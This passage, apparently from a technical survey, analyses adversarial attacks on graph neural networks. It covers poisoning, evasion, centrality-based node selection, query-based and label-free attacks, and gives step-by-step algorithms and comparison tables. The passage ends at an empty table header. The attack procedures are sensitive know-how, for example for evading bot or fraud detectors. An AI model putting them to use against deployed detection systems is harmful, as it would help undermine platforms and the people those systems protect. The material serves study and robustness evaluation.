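SGA is a targeted attack that reduces computation by searching only a small subgraph around the target. Its surrogate is a simplified GCN, which is identical to Nettack's surrogate when it has two layers.

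Two studies reached opposite results on whether SGA or PR-BCD is stronger on ogbn-arxiv. In the earlier one, Geisler and colleagues ran evasion attacks with a budget of a quarter of the target's degree. PR-BCD changed a GCN's predictions for 92% of target nodes, and SGA for 58%. Ngo and colleagues allowed five changes per target, and the rates were 39% for PR-BCD and 59% for SGA. Geisler and colleagues computed PR-BCD's changes on the victim itself and SGA's on a surrogate, whereas Ngo and colleagues used surrogates for both. In the earlier study, PR-BCD's lead shrank to 91% against 83% when the victim was the same type of model as SGA's surrogate, so PR-BCD's access to the victim probably explains much of the difference between the studies. The different budgets may explain some of the rest.

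Alom, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *GOttack*, narrow the search by structural role. They count how often each node occupies each of 73 positions, called orbits, such as the end of a chain or the centre of a star, in connected subgraphs of up to five nodes. Nodes whose two most frequent orbits are 15 and 18 become candidates. Both orbits lie at the edge of a subgraph, three or four steps from its far end. The attacker then uses Nettack's surrogate to choose which candidate to connect to the target or disconnect from it.

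The method is based on the observation that Nettack's first changes disproportionately involve nodes in the 15–18 group. On Cora, 24% of nodes belong to this group, but 77% of first changes involve one of them. On Polblogs, a network of political blogs, the figures are 9% and 97.5%. Alom and colleagues call the strategy universal, but the pattern is nearly absent on two of their five datasets. On Pubmed, 20% of nodes belong to the group and 25% of first changes involve one of them, and on BlogCatalog, a social network of bloggers, the figures are 3.3% and 2.5%.

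GOttack's lead over older methods is small. With one changed edge, it was the strongest attack in 7 of 15 combinations of dataset and undefended model. The overall rates that Alom and colleagues give, 52% for GOttack and 47% for Nettack, are medians. The mean of the 15 results is slightly lower for GOttack (45.9%) than for SGA (46.3%). In the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, whose authors include all four of GOttack's, Nettack ranks first on homophilous graphs.

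The table below describes each method in its usual setting, for N nodes. The times are those that Alom and colleagues measured, in seconds.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Aim | How the cost grows | Cora | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | The model's gradients, or a surrogate's | Targeted | Up to N² slopes per flip | 56 | 534 |
| Nettack | Links, features, training labels | Targeted | About N candidates per flip if every change touches the target | 60 | 244 |
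| Metattack | Links, features, training labels, usually the architecture | Global | T × N² per flip | – | – |
| PGD | The full model and the true labels | Global | N² numbers in memory | – | – |
| PR-BCD | The full model and the true labels | Either | Memory grows with the block size b | 242 | 240 |
| SGA | Links, features, training labels | Targeted | With the size of the subgraph | 32 | 68 |
| GOttack | Links, features, training labels | Targeted | One orbit count, up to N × (highest degree)⁴, then about a quarter of Nettack's candidates | 48 | 247 |

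*GOttack* states in its abstract that its attack takes about 55% of the running time of the fastest competitor. That ratio matches only the comparison with Nettack on BlogCatalog, where GOttack took 512 seconds and Nettack took 917. FGA, PR-BCD and SGA were all faster than both on that dataset, each taking less than 340 seconds.

### Why cross-entropy is a poor attack loss

Raising cross-entropy, the loss that models usually train on, works as an attack when there is one target. In a global attack, however, all nodes share one budget, and the loss determines which nodes the attacker uses it on.

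For two classes, let m be a node's margin in the scores before the softmax. The table shows how much each loss rises per unit decrease in m, for a small decrease caused by an edge flip. Only comparisons within a row matter, because multiplying all scores by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

| Attack loss | Already wrong (m = −3) | Barely right (m = 0.5) | Safely right (m = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
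| Cross-entropy | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Plain margin, −m | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carlini–Wagner, min(−m, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Tanh margin, tanh(−m) | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Negative probability | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

An attack that maximizes cross-entropy gains the most from nodes that the model already misclassifies, and pushing them further does not lower accuracy. Geisler and colleagues often saw the loss rise on large graphs while accuracy stayed the same. The Carlini–Wagner loss, borrowed from attacks on image classifiers, ignores misclassified nodes but rewards progress on confidently classified nodes as much as on nodes that are close to being misclassified. In the worst case, the attacker uses the whole budget on confident predictions without flipping any.

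Geisler and colleagues propose two replacements, masked cross-entropy and the tanh margin. Masked cross-entropy counts only the nodes that the model still classifies correctly. In a greedy attack on Pubmed, it reduced accuracy twice as much as ordinary cross-entropy did. In PGD it hardly helped, because a node stops contributing to the gradient once it is misclassified. The projection then lowers the probabilities of the edges that caused the misclassification, and the node is classified correctly again. The tanh margin still rewards pushing a node somewhat past the decision boundary, which prevents most of these reversals.

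### Newer losses for meta-gradient attacks

Metattack has the same problem with cross-entropy. GraD, a 2023 variant, replaces it with negative probability, the last row of the table above.

Peng and Xu (2026), in *Surrogate as Teacher*, go further with MetaDist, a global grey-box poisoning attack. They identify two more weaknesses in Metattack's pseudo-labels. Each label names a single class even when the surrogate was unsure, and the labels stay fixed while the graph changes. MetaDist uses two surrogates instead, a "teacher" that first trains on the clean graph and a "student" that trains on the attacked one. If $p_{i,c}$ and $q_{i,c}$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to class c for node i, the attack loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence over the unlabelled nodes $V_U$:

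$$\ell_{\text{attack}} = \frac{1}{|V_U|}\sum_{i \in V_U}\sum_c q_{i,c}\,\ln\frac{q_{i,c}}{p_{i,c}}.$$

The loss is large when the student assigns a high probability to a class and the teacher assigns it a low one. In each round, the student trains on the current graph, the teacher takes one small step along the student's last training gradient, and the attacker flips the edge with the best meta-gradient score. The small step keeps the teacher usable on the changed graph without making it a copy of the student.

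Peng and Xu let each attack change up to 5% of the edges, then trained a new GCN on the modified graph. The table shows that GCN's accuracy in per cent. AtkSE and Metacon-S are earlier refinements of Metattack.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 72.1 | 95.2 | 85.6 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 83.7 | 72.4 | 93.2 | 85.7 |
| PGD, Carlini–Wagner | 80.5 | 70.0 | 85.7 | 83.4 |
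| Metattack, training labels | 78.5 | 69.4 | 87.7 | 82.4 |
| Metattack, pseudo-labels | 75.2 | 68.3 | 77.6 | 80.6 |
| AtkSE | 77.2 | 65.2 | 76.0 | 75.4 |
| Metacon-S | 76.8 | 67.3 | 74.0 | 78.6 |
| GraD | 69.5 | 60.5 | 74.4 | 79.9 |
| MetaDist | 67.2 | 57.6 | 68.1 | 73.8 |

PGD with cross-entropy did no harm on three of the four graphs. Two likely reasons are the cross-entropy loss and PGD's assumption that the model's weights stay fixed, since the attacked models here were retrained.

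Most of MetaDist's strength comes from its loss. Replacing that loss with ordinary KL divergence, which behaves much like cross-entropy, raised the victim's accuracy on Cora from 67.2% to 75.0%, while keeping the loss but fixing the teacher raised it only to 68.4%. Peng and Xu partly credit the larger gradients that reverse KL produces near the decision boundary. Gradient size alone cannot explain the difference, since it does not affect which edge ranks first. Their other explanation is more convincing. The errors GraD causes mostly have a confidence between 0.4 and 0.7, so a slightly different model may not repeat them, while those MetaDist causes mostly have a confidence near 1.

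### What missing labels cost the attacker

All the grey-box attacks above use the victim's training labels. To examine how much Metattack depends on them, Zhan and Pei (2021), in *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, checked where its changes fall on Cora. With a budget of 25% of the edges, Metattack made more changes between training and non-training nodes than the original graph had edges between them. A random tenth of the nodes served as the training set, so about 18% of the edges, or some 900, should connect the two groups. More than 900 of the 1,267 changes, or over 70%, were therefore between training and non-training nodes. This makes sense for a poisoning attack, because false links near labelled nodes distort the weights that the model applies to every node.

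It also makes the attack easy to defeat. Zhan and Pei trained the GCN on the validation nodes, a separate labelled set normally reserved for tuning, and used the old training nodes for validation. Accuracy rose from 72% to 81% at a 10% budget and from 56% to 81% at a 20% budget. The defender needs a second labelled set, and the attacker must not know about the swap. Peng and Xu also give their attacker the training data, so the same swap may weaken MetaDist.

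Zhan and Pei then designed the Black-Box Gradient Attack, in which the attacker knows the links and features but needs no labels.

1. Group the nodes by spectral clustering, which finds clusters without labels, and treat the clusters as pseudo-labels.
2. Train a linearised GCN on a random set of nodes with these pseudo-labels.
3. Split the nodes into five parts, train on each part separately, and compute a meta-gradient score for every pair of nodes each time.
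4. Discard the half of the pairs whose five scores vary most, add up the scores of the others, and flip the best pair. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

Step 4 favours changes that do harm regardless of which nodes the victim trains on. The attacker is also not allowed to link nodes whose features have almost nothing in common, since some defences remove such links.

The table shows the share of nodes that a GCN misclassified when the attacker did not know its training set. Metattack uses the same pseudo-labels here.

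| Attack | Cora, 20% budget | Cora, 80% | Cora-ML, 20% | Cora-ML, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random added edges | 21.3% | 32.7% | 24.8% | 47.7% |
| Metattack | 22.6% | 32.7% | 28.1% | 46.9% |
| Black-Box Gradient Attack | 23.9% | 37.1% | 30.3% | 60.4% |

In the swap experiment, Metattack caused 44% misclassification before the swap, with the true training labels and a 20% budget. Without the true labels, the best attack caused 24% on Cora, less than three points more than random edges, although the ban on linking dissimilar nodes accounts for some of the gap between 44% and 24%. Even with a budget of 80% of the edges, which is more than most real attackers could change, it caused only 37%.

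## Attacks that choose nodes by their position in the graph

On many networks, an attacker can see every link but has no labels and no model to take gradients from. The attacker can still compute centrality measures, which score a node's importance from the links alone. Several attacks use these scores to decide where to make changes. Some pick the most central nodes, and others pick the least central.

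The table shows five common measures on a small star-shaped graph, which has a hub linked to four leaves that have no other links. The last column shows how computing time grows with the number of nodes n and edges m, as Hussain and colleagues list it, where t is the number of rounds in an iterative calculation.

| Measure | What it scores | Hub | Leaf | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | Number of links | 4 | 1 | m |
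| PageRank | Share of visits by a walker who follows a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random node | 0.48 | 0.13 | t × m |
| Betweenness | Pairs of other nodes whose shortest path runs through the node | 6 | 0 | n × m |
| Closeness | 1 divided by the average distance to the other nodes | 1 | 0.57 | n × m |
| Eigenvector centrality | A score proportional to the sum of the neighbours' scores (only ratios matter) | 2 | 1 | m |

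All five rank the hub first here, but their rankings can differ on larger graphs. For example, a node with only two links has high betweenness if it is the only bridge between two communities. Computing times also differ a lot. On Pubmed, Hussain and colleagues needed 325 minutes to compute betweenness and 66 minutes for closeness.

### Which nodes to give false features

The attacker in the 2020 study by Ma and colleagues adds the same vector ε to the features of a few nodes and must choose which ones. The derivation starts from a GCN that takes plain averages. Let $M_{ij} = 1/\tilde{d}_i$ if j is i or a neighbour of i, and 0 otherwise. This is the probability that a random walker who can move or stay put goes from i to j in one step. $[M^L]_{ji}$ is then the probability of going from j to i in L steps. It is also the weight of i's features in j's class scores in an L-layer network without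 ReLU.

With ReLU, some of the paths between i and j are blocked. Ma and colleagues assume that every path stays open with the same probability ρ. If $H_j$ holds j's class scores and W is the product of all the weight matrices, the expected effect of i's features on j is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial H_j}{\partial X_i}\right] = \rho\,[M^L]_{ji}\,W.$$

The loss for node j is its highest class score minus the score of its true class. If the model is wrong about j, the slope of this loss is +1 for the predicted class, −1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If the model is right, the slope is 0 for every class. Ma and colleagues also assume that class frequencies and the model's error rates are the same everywhere in the graph, so the expected slope is the same vector c for every node. Adding up the effects on all nodes j gives the expected change in loss from perturbing node i:

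$$\delta_i = \sum_j c^{\top}\big(\rho\,[M^L]_{ji}\,W\big)\,\epsilon = C \sum_j [M^L]_{ji}, \qquad C = \rho\, c^{\top} W \epsilon.$$

The attacker doesn't know C, but C is the same for every node, so the attacker can rank each node i by the sum of column i of $M^L$. Ma and colleagues call this score the random walk column sum (RWCS). It closely resembles PageRank but has no random jumps.

In the star, the hub has $\tilde{d} = 5$ and each leaf has $\tilde{d} = 2$. For one step, the hub's column sums to 1/5 + 4 × 1/2 = 2.2, and a leaf's to 1/2 + 1/5 = 0.7. For two steps, the sums are 1.84 and 0.79. A false feature at the hub therefore has about 3.1 times the total effect of one at a leaf after one step, and about 2.3 times after two.

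The derivation has two weaknesses. By definition, the entry of c for class k is the share of nodes that the model assigns to k minus the share that belong to k. If the model predicts each class about as often as it occurs, c is near zero, so C is too, and the formula gives little reason to prefer any node. The ranking also helps the attacker only if C is positive, which depends on the choice of ε.

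### Why the loss rises while accuracy levels off

Ma and colleagues attacked a GCN on Citeseer with increasingly large feature changes. Choosing nodes by RWCS raised the loss almost in proportion to the size of the change, and much faster than choosing them by degree or betweenness, but accuracy soon stopped falling.

One reason is that high-scoring nodes often influence the same targets, so an attacker who takes the top of the list wastes part of the budget. If a false feature at the hub flips all four leaves, for example, perturbing a leaf as well raises the loss but adds few errors, because the model already misclassifies the others. Another reason is that the loss in the derivation has zero slope for every node that the model classifies correctly, so RWCS ranks nodes by their effect on existing errors. The same weakness makes cross-entropy a poor loss for global attacks.

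If perturbing one node is enough to flip any target that can be flipped, choosing nodes becomes a coverage problem, in which the attacker picks a few nodes that together can flip as many targets as possible. Each additional node tends to add fewer new targets, and a greedy attacker, who always picks the node that adds the most, is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage. Ma and colleagues show that the misclassification rate behaves approximately like this under a strict condition. For an attack on 27 nodes, the condition requires that more than 27/28, or 96%, of the targets flipped by a set of perturbed nodes could also be flipped by perturbing just one node in the set.

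Their corrected method, GC-RWCS (greedily corrected RWCS), applies this idea without knowing which targets actually flip:

1. For each target, find the 30 nodes with the most influence on it according to $M^4$, and treat each of them as able to flip it.
2. Among the nodes below the degree cap, pick the one that covers the most targets.
3. Remove the targets it covers, and remove the node and its direct neighbours from the list of candidates.
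4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.

The 63% guarantee applies to the assumed coverage, not to the victim model's actual errors. On Citeseer, GC-RWCS raised the loss less than any other method but lowered accuracy the most once the feature changes were large.

### How much position alone achieves

Ma and colleagues let the attacker change 1% of the nodes (27 on Cora), but none of the 10% with the most links. They changed 2% of each chosen node's features and averaged the results over 40 random splits into training, validation and test nodes. They attacked the usual two-layer GCN; JKNetConcat, a seven-layer "jumping knowledge" network that joins the outputs of all its layers; and GAT, a graph attention network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

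| Choice of nodes | Cora, GCN | Cora, JKNetConcat | Cora, GAT | Citeseer, GCN | Pubmed, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.6 | 86.2 | 87.8 | 75.1 | 85.7 |
| Random | 81.3 | 68.8 | 72.9 | 71.3 | 82.0 |
| Degree | 78.2 | 60.7 | 66.5 | 67.5 | 78.9 |
| Betweenness | 79.7 | 60.5 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 78.5 |
| PageRank | 79.4 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 70.1 | 80.3 |
| RWCS | 79.5 | 71.2 | 71.1 | 69.9 | 79.8 |
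| GC-RWCS | 78.5 | 52.7 | 58.1 | 65.1 | 77.3 |

The fall in accuracy from 86.2% to 52.7% on JKNetConcat is the most impressive result, but attacking randomly chosen nodes causes about half of that fall. With the GCN on Cora, GC-RWCS does no better than choosing the best-connected nodes below the cap. RWCS is weaker than random choice on JKNetConcat. When the cap excludes the top 30% of nodes instead, RWCS is also slightly weaker than random choice with the GCN on Cora (82.8% accuracy against 82.6%).

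The attacker does not need to know how many layers the victim model has. When Ma and colleagues varied L from 3 to 7, the results usually changed by less than two points, although the GCN has two layers and the JK-Nets have seven.

Their experiments do not quite match the attacker they describe, who has no access to the model. To build ε, they averaged the victim's own gradients over all nodes, picked the features with the largest averages, and moved each by 1 in the direction that raises the loss. They argue that someone who knows the subject could guess which features matter. The formula also doesn't limit the feature values, so a feature that records whether a word occurs could become 2 or −1, and a platform could easily reject such values.

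In a test on two artificial graphs, the attacker didn't need gradients because it knew in advance a couple of the features that determine the labels. On one graph, GC-RWCS lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.6% to 74.0%, while choosing nodes by degree lowered it to 77.9%. On the other graph, the two methods had nearly the same effect, with accuracies of 77.5% and 77.4%.

### Treating the attack as a problem of spreading influence

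*Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (Ma, Deng and Mei, 2021) replaced both the source of the feature changes and the rule for choosing nodes. The gradients came from 20 GCNs trained separately from the victim, on different splits. The attacker therefore no longer needs access to the victim's internals, but now needs labelled nodes to train the 20 models.

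The new rule comes from research on social networks, where influence maximisation means choosing a few people to start a trend so that it reaches as many others as possible. In that research, a person joins once enough influence has arrived from others. Under the same assumption about ReLU as before, a GCN misclassifies node j when

$$\sum_{i \in S} [M^L]_{ji} > \theta_j,$$

where S is the set of perturbed nodes. The threshold $\theta_j$ is j's original margin divided by the effect of ε on that margin, so nodes with safe predictions have high thresholds. The attacker cannot compute the thresholds and instead assumes that they follow a simple distribution. If it is uniform with upper limit a, the attacker should maximise

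$$\sum_j \min\Big(\sum_{i \in S} [M^L]_{ji},\; a\Big).$$

Because of the min, a target adds nothing more to the attacker's score once enough influence has reached it. With a very large a, the formula reduces to RWCS. Ma, Deng and Mei set a to 0.01, so a target counts as fully covered once the perturbed nodes supply 1% of its input. A second version uses a normal distribution.

The gains over GC-RWCS were small. With the 10% cap, the better of the two versions lowered GCN accuracy to 68.8% on Cora, compared with 70.0% for GC-RWCS, and to 67.5% on Pubmed, compared with 70.4%. On Citeseer, both methods lowered it to 60.5%. The largest gain in the main results was about five points, for GAT on Pubmed with the 30% cap.

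*GAIM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) chooses the nodes and the feature changes together, and gives each node its own change. The attacker trains a linear surrogate, the simplified GCN that SGA also uses. Because the surrogate is linear, each feature of a candidate node i affects the margin of a nearby node j through a constant coefficient. The best change therefore moves the feature to its highest or lowest permitted value, depending on the coefficient's sign. The attacker keeps the few changes with the largest effects and checks whether they flip j. The candidate's score is the largest number of nearby nodes that it can push into the same wrong class. Requiring one class prevents a candidate's feature changes from working against each other. Finally, the attacker combines the changes that recur most often across the flipped nodes.

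With 1% of nodes and 2% of features, GAIM lowered a two-layer GCN's accuracy on Cora from 86.3% to 67.6%, while choosing nodes by degree lowered it to 80.0%. Most of this lead comes from the tailored feature changes. When Yang and colleagues made the same feature change to every chosen node, GAIM lowered accuracy to 77.7%, about two points below the degree method. The attacker also needs features and training labels for the surrogate, so GAIM is a black-box attack only in the sense that it doesn't access the victim model.

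In the same study, three older attacks, GC-RWCS and the two influence-maximisation attacks, were weaker than random choice on Pubmed for all three models tested. The GCN's accuracy was 82.1% under GC-RWCS, compared with 81.3% when nodes were chosen at random and 74.3% when they were chosen by degree. In Ma and colleagues' 2020 results, GC-RWCS was slightly stronger than degree on the same graph. Both studies used a two-layer GCN, the same split proportions and the same node and feature budgets, so the difference probably comes from the feature changes or the code. Choosing nodes by degree was effective in both studies, so it is a safer baseline for testing a defence.

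### Which nodes to join with false edges

Structack, by Hussain and colleagues, adds edges instead of changing features. It picks nodes with low centrality and links ones that are far apart. It uses low-centrality nodes because the GCN scales each edge by $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u \tilde{d}_w}$, which gives an edge the most weight when both ends have few links. It links distant nodes because of homophily. Nodes in the same tightly linked community tend to share a class, and nodes far apart usually belong to different communities, so an edge between them is likely to join different classes.

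Hussain and colleagues tested both ideas. They sorted the nodes of five graphs into ten groups by degree and added random edges between each pair of groups. Retrained GCNs lost the most accuracy when the added edges joined two low-degree nodes. A similar test showed that edges between distant nodes did more harm than edges between close ones.

For a budget of k edges, Structack works as follows:

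1. Take the 2k nodes with the lowest centrality and divide them into a lower and an upper half.
2. Pair each node in one half with a node in the other, so that the total similarity of the pairs is as small as possible. A standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing.
3. Add an edge between the two nodes of each pair.

Similarity can be measured by how close two nodes are in the graph, by the density of links between their communities, or by Katz similarity, which counts all paths between two nodes and gives short ones more weight. Hussain and colleagues tried 24 combinations of centrality and similarity, including random choices. The best seven did not differ significantly, and the choice of centrality mattered more than the choice of similarity.

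The table shows GCN accuracy in per cent after retraining, when the attacker can change up to 5% of the edges. DICE is a simple attack that uses the labels to remove edges within classes and add edges between classes.

| Attack | Attacker's data | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | Polblogs | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.9 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Random edges | Links | 72.6 | 80.6 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 85.9 |
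| Structack, best seven versions | Links | 71.3–71.9 | 78.4–79.0 | 80.1–80.5 | 75.3–78.9 | 84.2–84.8 |
| DICE | Links, labels | 70.6 | 80.1 | 80.7 | 82.4 | 83.3 |
| Metattack | Links, features, some labels | 69.2 | 76.8 | 80.0 | 77.0 | – |
| PGD | The same, plus the model's parameters | 63.8 | 75.2 | 80.2 | 83.3 | 82.6 |

On Cora, Structack lowers accuracy by about five points, compared with three for random edges. It does well on Polblogs, where some versions beat every attack that uses more information. On Citeseer it lowers accuracy by at most 0.6 points, which is less than the variation between runs, although PGD can lower it by eight points with the same number of changes. Resisting Structack on Citeseer is therefore little evidence that a defence works.

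Structack's clearest advantage is its speed. On Pubmed, the version that uses degree and communities ran in 1.7 minutes and used less than 1 GB of memory. PGD took about 26 hours, and Metattack had not finished after three weeks. Both were too large for the GPU, so they ran on the CPU.

Structack is also easy to detect. Hussain and colleagues compared each graph before and after an attack, using a statistical test on node degrees and on clustering coefficients, which measure how many of a node's neighbours are linked to each other. On Cora, most versions of Structack passed only up to a budget of 38 edges (0.75%), but the accuracy figures come from a budget of 253 edges (about 5%). Random edges passed up to 2.5%, and PGD up to 7.5%. Metattack passed only up to 1%, so its accuracy figure also comes from an attack that the test would detect. Hussain and colleagues note that the test ignores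 the normal growth of a network, and that real attackers may not be able to join any two nodes.

### Central nodes for features, peripheral nodes for edges

The two recommendations are compatible because they concern different changes. Altering a node's features changes what that node passes on through its existing links. A hub has more links, so its altered features affect more nodes. In the star, the hub's column sum was 2.2 and a leaf's was 0.7. With the GCN's own scaling, the sums are closer, at 1.46 and 0.82, but the hub's is still larger.

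The effect of a false edge depends on how many other neighbors its two endpoints have. If an attacker joins a leaf of one star to a leaf of a separate star, each leaf then has $\tilde{d} = 3$, so the new edge has weight 1/3. If the attacker joins the two hubs instead, each hub has $\tilde{d} = 6$, and the edge has weight 1/6.

A second layer complicates the comparison, because a hub passes some of the false information on to its leaves. In a two-layer GCN without ReLU, connecting two leaves means that 31% of the input weight at each of those leaves and 7% at each hub comes from the other star. Connecting the hubs instead makes these shares 18% at each hub and 6% at each of the eight leaves. The total effect is similar, but the edge between leaves concentrates it on two nodes, which are then more likely to cross the decision boundary. If the nodes have very small margins, an attacker might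 do better by connecting the hubs.

Later studies fit this division. In the tests by Ngo and colleagues, three strong attacks misled undefended models on 88% of Cora targets that had one link, 50% of those with eight, and 6% of those with fourteen. According to *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025), successful attacks usually connect a target to nodes of another class that have fewer links than average and that the model classifies with high confidence.

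Centrality remains useful for choosing nodes when the attacker changes a node's data. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) concerns models that detect faults or intrusions in a network of sensors. The attacker perturbs other sensors to affect the model's output for a target sensor. Of six measures for choosing which sensors to perturb, including degree, closeness and betweenness, eigenvector centrality gave the strongest attack at every budget.

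### A baseline that links targets to hubs

Ngo and colleagues also introduced L¹D-RND, a deliberately simple targeted attack that seems to break the rule for edges. For each change, the attacker tosses a coin. On heads, they draw a random sample of nodes that are not linked to the target and connect the target to the one with the highest degree. The sampling prevents the attacker from using the same hub every time. On tails, they draw a sample of the target's original neighbours and cut the link to the one with the highest "influence score", which is the sum of the absolute feature values of the neighbour and all nodes linked to it.

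In a citation network, the score roughly counts the words in a paper and the papers linked to it, so it rises with degree. Both halves of the attack therefore tend to select well-connected nodes. The attacker needs only the links and features and doesn't train a surrogate model. On Cora, the attack can target 50 nodes, with one change each, in about 0.2 seconds.

With the GCN's usual scaling, this is close to the worst choice, because the added hub has little weight and so did the removed neighbour. Ngo and colleagues suggest that hubs are harmful because they gather messages from many neighbours. That explanation works better for models that add up their neighbours' values without scaling. If every node in the star has the feature 1, the hub's value after one such layer is 5 and a leaf's is 2, so in the second layer a link to the hub adds more than twice as much as a link to a leaf. Ngo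 and colleagues' tuning could choose sums, averages or maxima for several of the victim models, so the best node to link to may differ between victims with the same name. L¹D-RND was the weakest of the seven attacks on undefended models for homophilous graphs, but it beat gradient-based attacks against some defences.

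## Attacks that query the model, add nodes or use deletion requests

An attacker who picks nodes by centrality gets no feedback on whether a change worked. Some attackers can query the model, meaning they submit a changed graph and read the model's answer. They can then keep the changes that help, without needing gradients or a surrogate model. Others see no answers but can add nodes by opening new accounts, and can later demand that the platform erase those accounts.

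### Searching with class probabilities

If the model returns class probabilities, the attacker can use any search method that needs only the values of the function it minimises. *Derivative-free optimization adversarial attacks for graph convolutional networks* introduces DFDA, which attacks one node at a time by minimising the margin between the node's original class and the class that originally came second.

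To stay within the budget, DFDA stores each candidate change as a short list of links to flip. In each round, a genetic algorithm generates three lists by randomly altering earlier ones. The attacker queries the model with each list and passes the best result back to the algorithm.

The table shows the results for 50 Cora nodes, with five flips each. The attacker queried a GCN trained on the clean graph, and the researchers then retrained it on the changed graph. The three lists per round determine the number of queries.

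| Rounds | Queries per target | Targets flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 68% |
| 25 | 75 | 82% |
| 50 | 150 | 80% |
| 100 | 300 | 94% |
| 200 | 600 | 94% |

The choice of search algorithm may matter little. On the one node used to compare algorithms, random search reached a margin of −0.67 after 100 rounds, and the genetic algorithm reached −0.70.

With eight flips per target, DFDA misled the GCN on 95% of Cora targets and 98% of Citeseer targets, compared with 85% and 74% for Nettack. With two flips per target on Cora, Nettack misled it on 69% of targets and DFDA on 63%. Nettack makes no queries but needs the training labels.

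Editing features worked much less well than editing edges. Ten feature changes flipped 30% of Cora targets, while two edge changes flipped 60%. *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also restricts its query-based attack to edges, citing a comparison in which about 100 feature changes did as much harm as five edge changes.

### When the model returns only a class

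*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced a genetic attack that needs the model's confidence and a reinforcement-learning attack, RL-S2V, that needs only the predicted class. In RL-S2V, the attacker trains a second neural network, the agent, by trial and error. Given a graph, the agent picks two nodes and adds a link between them or removes the existing one. Once it has made the allowed number of changes, it is rewarded if the model's prediction is wrong and penalized if the prediction is right. Training takes many queries, but the trained agent can attack new graphs without querying the model.

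The main test was graph classification, where the model assigns one class to a whole graph. With three classes of 5,000 graphs each, guessing would give 33% accuracy. According to *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, both attacks reduced the model's accuracy to between 40% and 60%. The survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) reports that a later agent, ReWatt, outperformed RL-S2V, partly because it balanced added and removed edges better.

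An attacker can also search for changes to a single graph using only predicted classes. *Hard Label Black Box Node Injection Attack on Graph Neural Network* (Zhou, Dong and colleagues, 2022), a student project, does this by adapting an earlier attack on edges. The attacker adds a few new nodes to the graph, gives each of their possible links a number, and flips the links whose number is at least 0.5. Multiplying all the numbers by a growing factor flips more links, until the predicted class changes. The attacker finds the factor at which this happens by binary search, which takes several queries each time, and uses it to work out which adjustments to the numbers would change the class with fewer flips.

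On COIL-DEL, a dataset of small graphs that represent objects from 100 classes, the attack succeeded on 52% of graphs when the new nodes could make up to 10% of the graph, using 544 queries on average. With a 20% limit, it succeeded on 71% and used 632 queries. On IMDB-BINARY, a two-class dataset of actor networks, it succeeded on 28% with the 10% limit.

The search accounts for only some of the attack's successes. In one test with the 10% limit, 51 of 145 successes on COIL-DEL and 14 of 21 on IMDB-BINARY came when the attacker attached the new nodes, before any search.

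### What query limits change

In the DFDA test, a cap of 30 queries per target would have cut the attack's success rate from 94% to 68%, while a cap of 300 would have made no difference. The effect of hiding the probabilities is harder to estimate, because DFDA attacks single nodes and Zhou and colleagues attack whole graphs.

Slow answers can be as effective as a cap on queries. Each week, the imaginary bot detector described earlier reveals only whether an account survives. At one query a week, 75 queries would take 17 months and 544 would take more than ten years, while the platform retrains its model every month. Testing several accounts at once would be faster, but the attacker has only 20 to lose.

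On a live network, each query also requires real edits. DFDA's 300 queries with five flips each add up to 1,500 link changes, not counting those needed to undo them, while the bot detector's threat model allows 60. These attacks therefore suit a service that accepts uploaded graphs better. In *Cluster Attack*, Wang et al. (2022) group targets that a fake node would affect in similar ways, and report success with fewer queries as a result.

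### Attacking without any answers

Outsiders can't query some models. In *Blindfolded Attackers Still Threatening*, Xu, Sun and colleagues give the example of a bank's credit-risk model that only staff can use. An attacker using their method, STACK, knows the graph's links but has no labels, makes no queries and doesn't know whether the model is a GNN.

STACK relies on a feature that many graph models share. They repeatedly multiply node values by a matrix of the form

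$$S = D^{-\alpha} A\, D^{-1+\alpha},$$

where A includes a link from each node to itself and D contains the resulting degrees. Setting α to 1/2 gives the GCN's scaling, and setting it to 1 gives a random walk. The attacker looks for the edge flips that change S the most, as measured by

$$\big\| (S')^k - S^k \big\|_F,$$

the square root of the sum of all squared changes in the entries. Xu and colleagues set k to 1. In the earlier example of two separate stars, with α = 1/2, joining two leaves changes S by 0.54 and joining the two hubs changes it by 0.26. Like Structack, this measure favours edges between nodes with few links.

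The attacker doesn't know α, but the eigenvalues of S are the same for every α. STACK therefore maximises a lower bound on the change that depends only on the eigenvalues. Computing them exactly for every possible flip would be slow, so the attacker estimates each new eigenvalue with

$$\lambda' \approx \lambda + \Delta A_{pq}\big(2u_p u_q - \lambda(u_p^2 + u_q^2)\big).$$

Here $\Delta A_{pq}$ is 1 if the attacker adds an edge between p and q and −1 if they delete one, and u is the eigenvector for λ, scaled so that $u^{\top} D u = 1$. The attacker scores 20,000 random pairs, flips the best one, updates the eigenvectors and repeats. When the accumulated error grows too large, they recompute everything exactly.

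The table shows how much a GCN's macro-F1 fell when the attacker could change 10% of the edges. Macro-F1 is an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight. Telecom is a network of 34,210 phone users built from call logs, and the task is to find fraudsters. The white-box attack is a version of PGD.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
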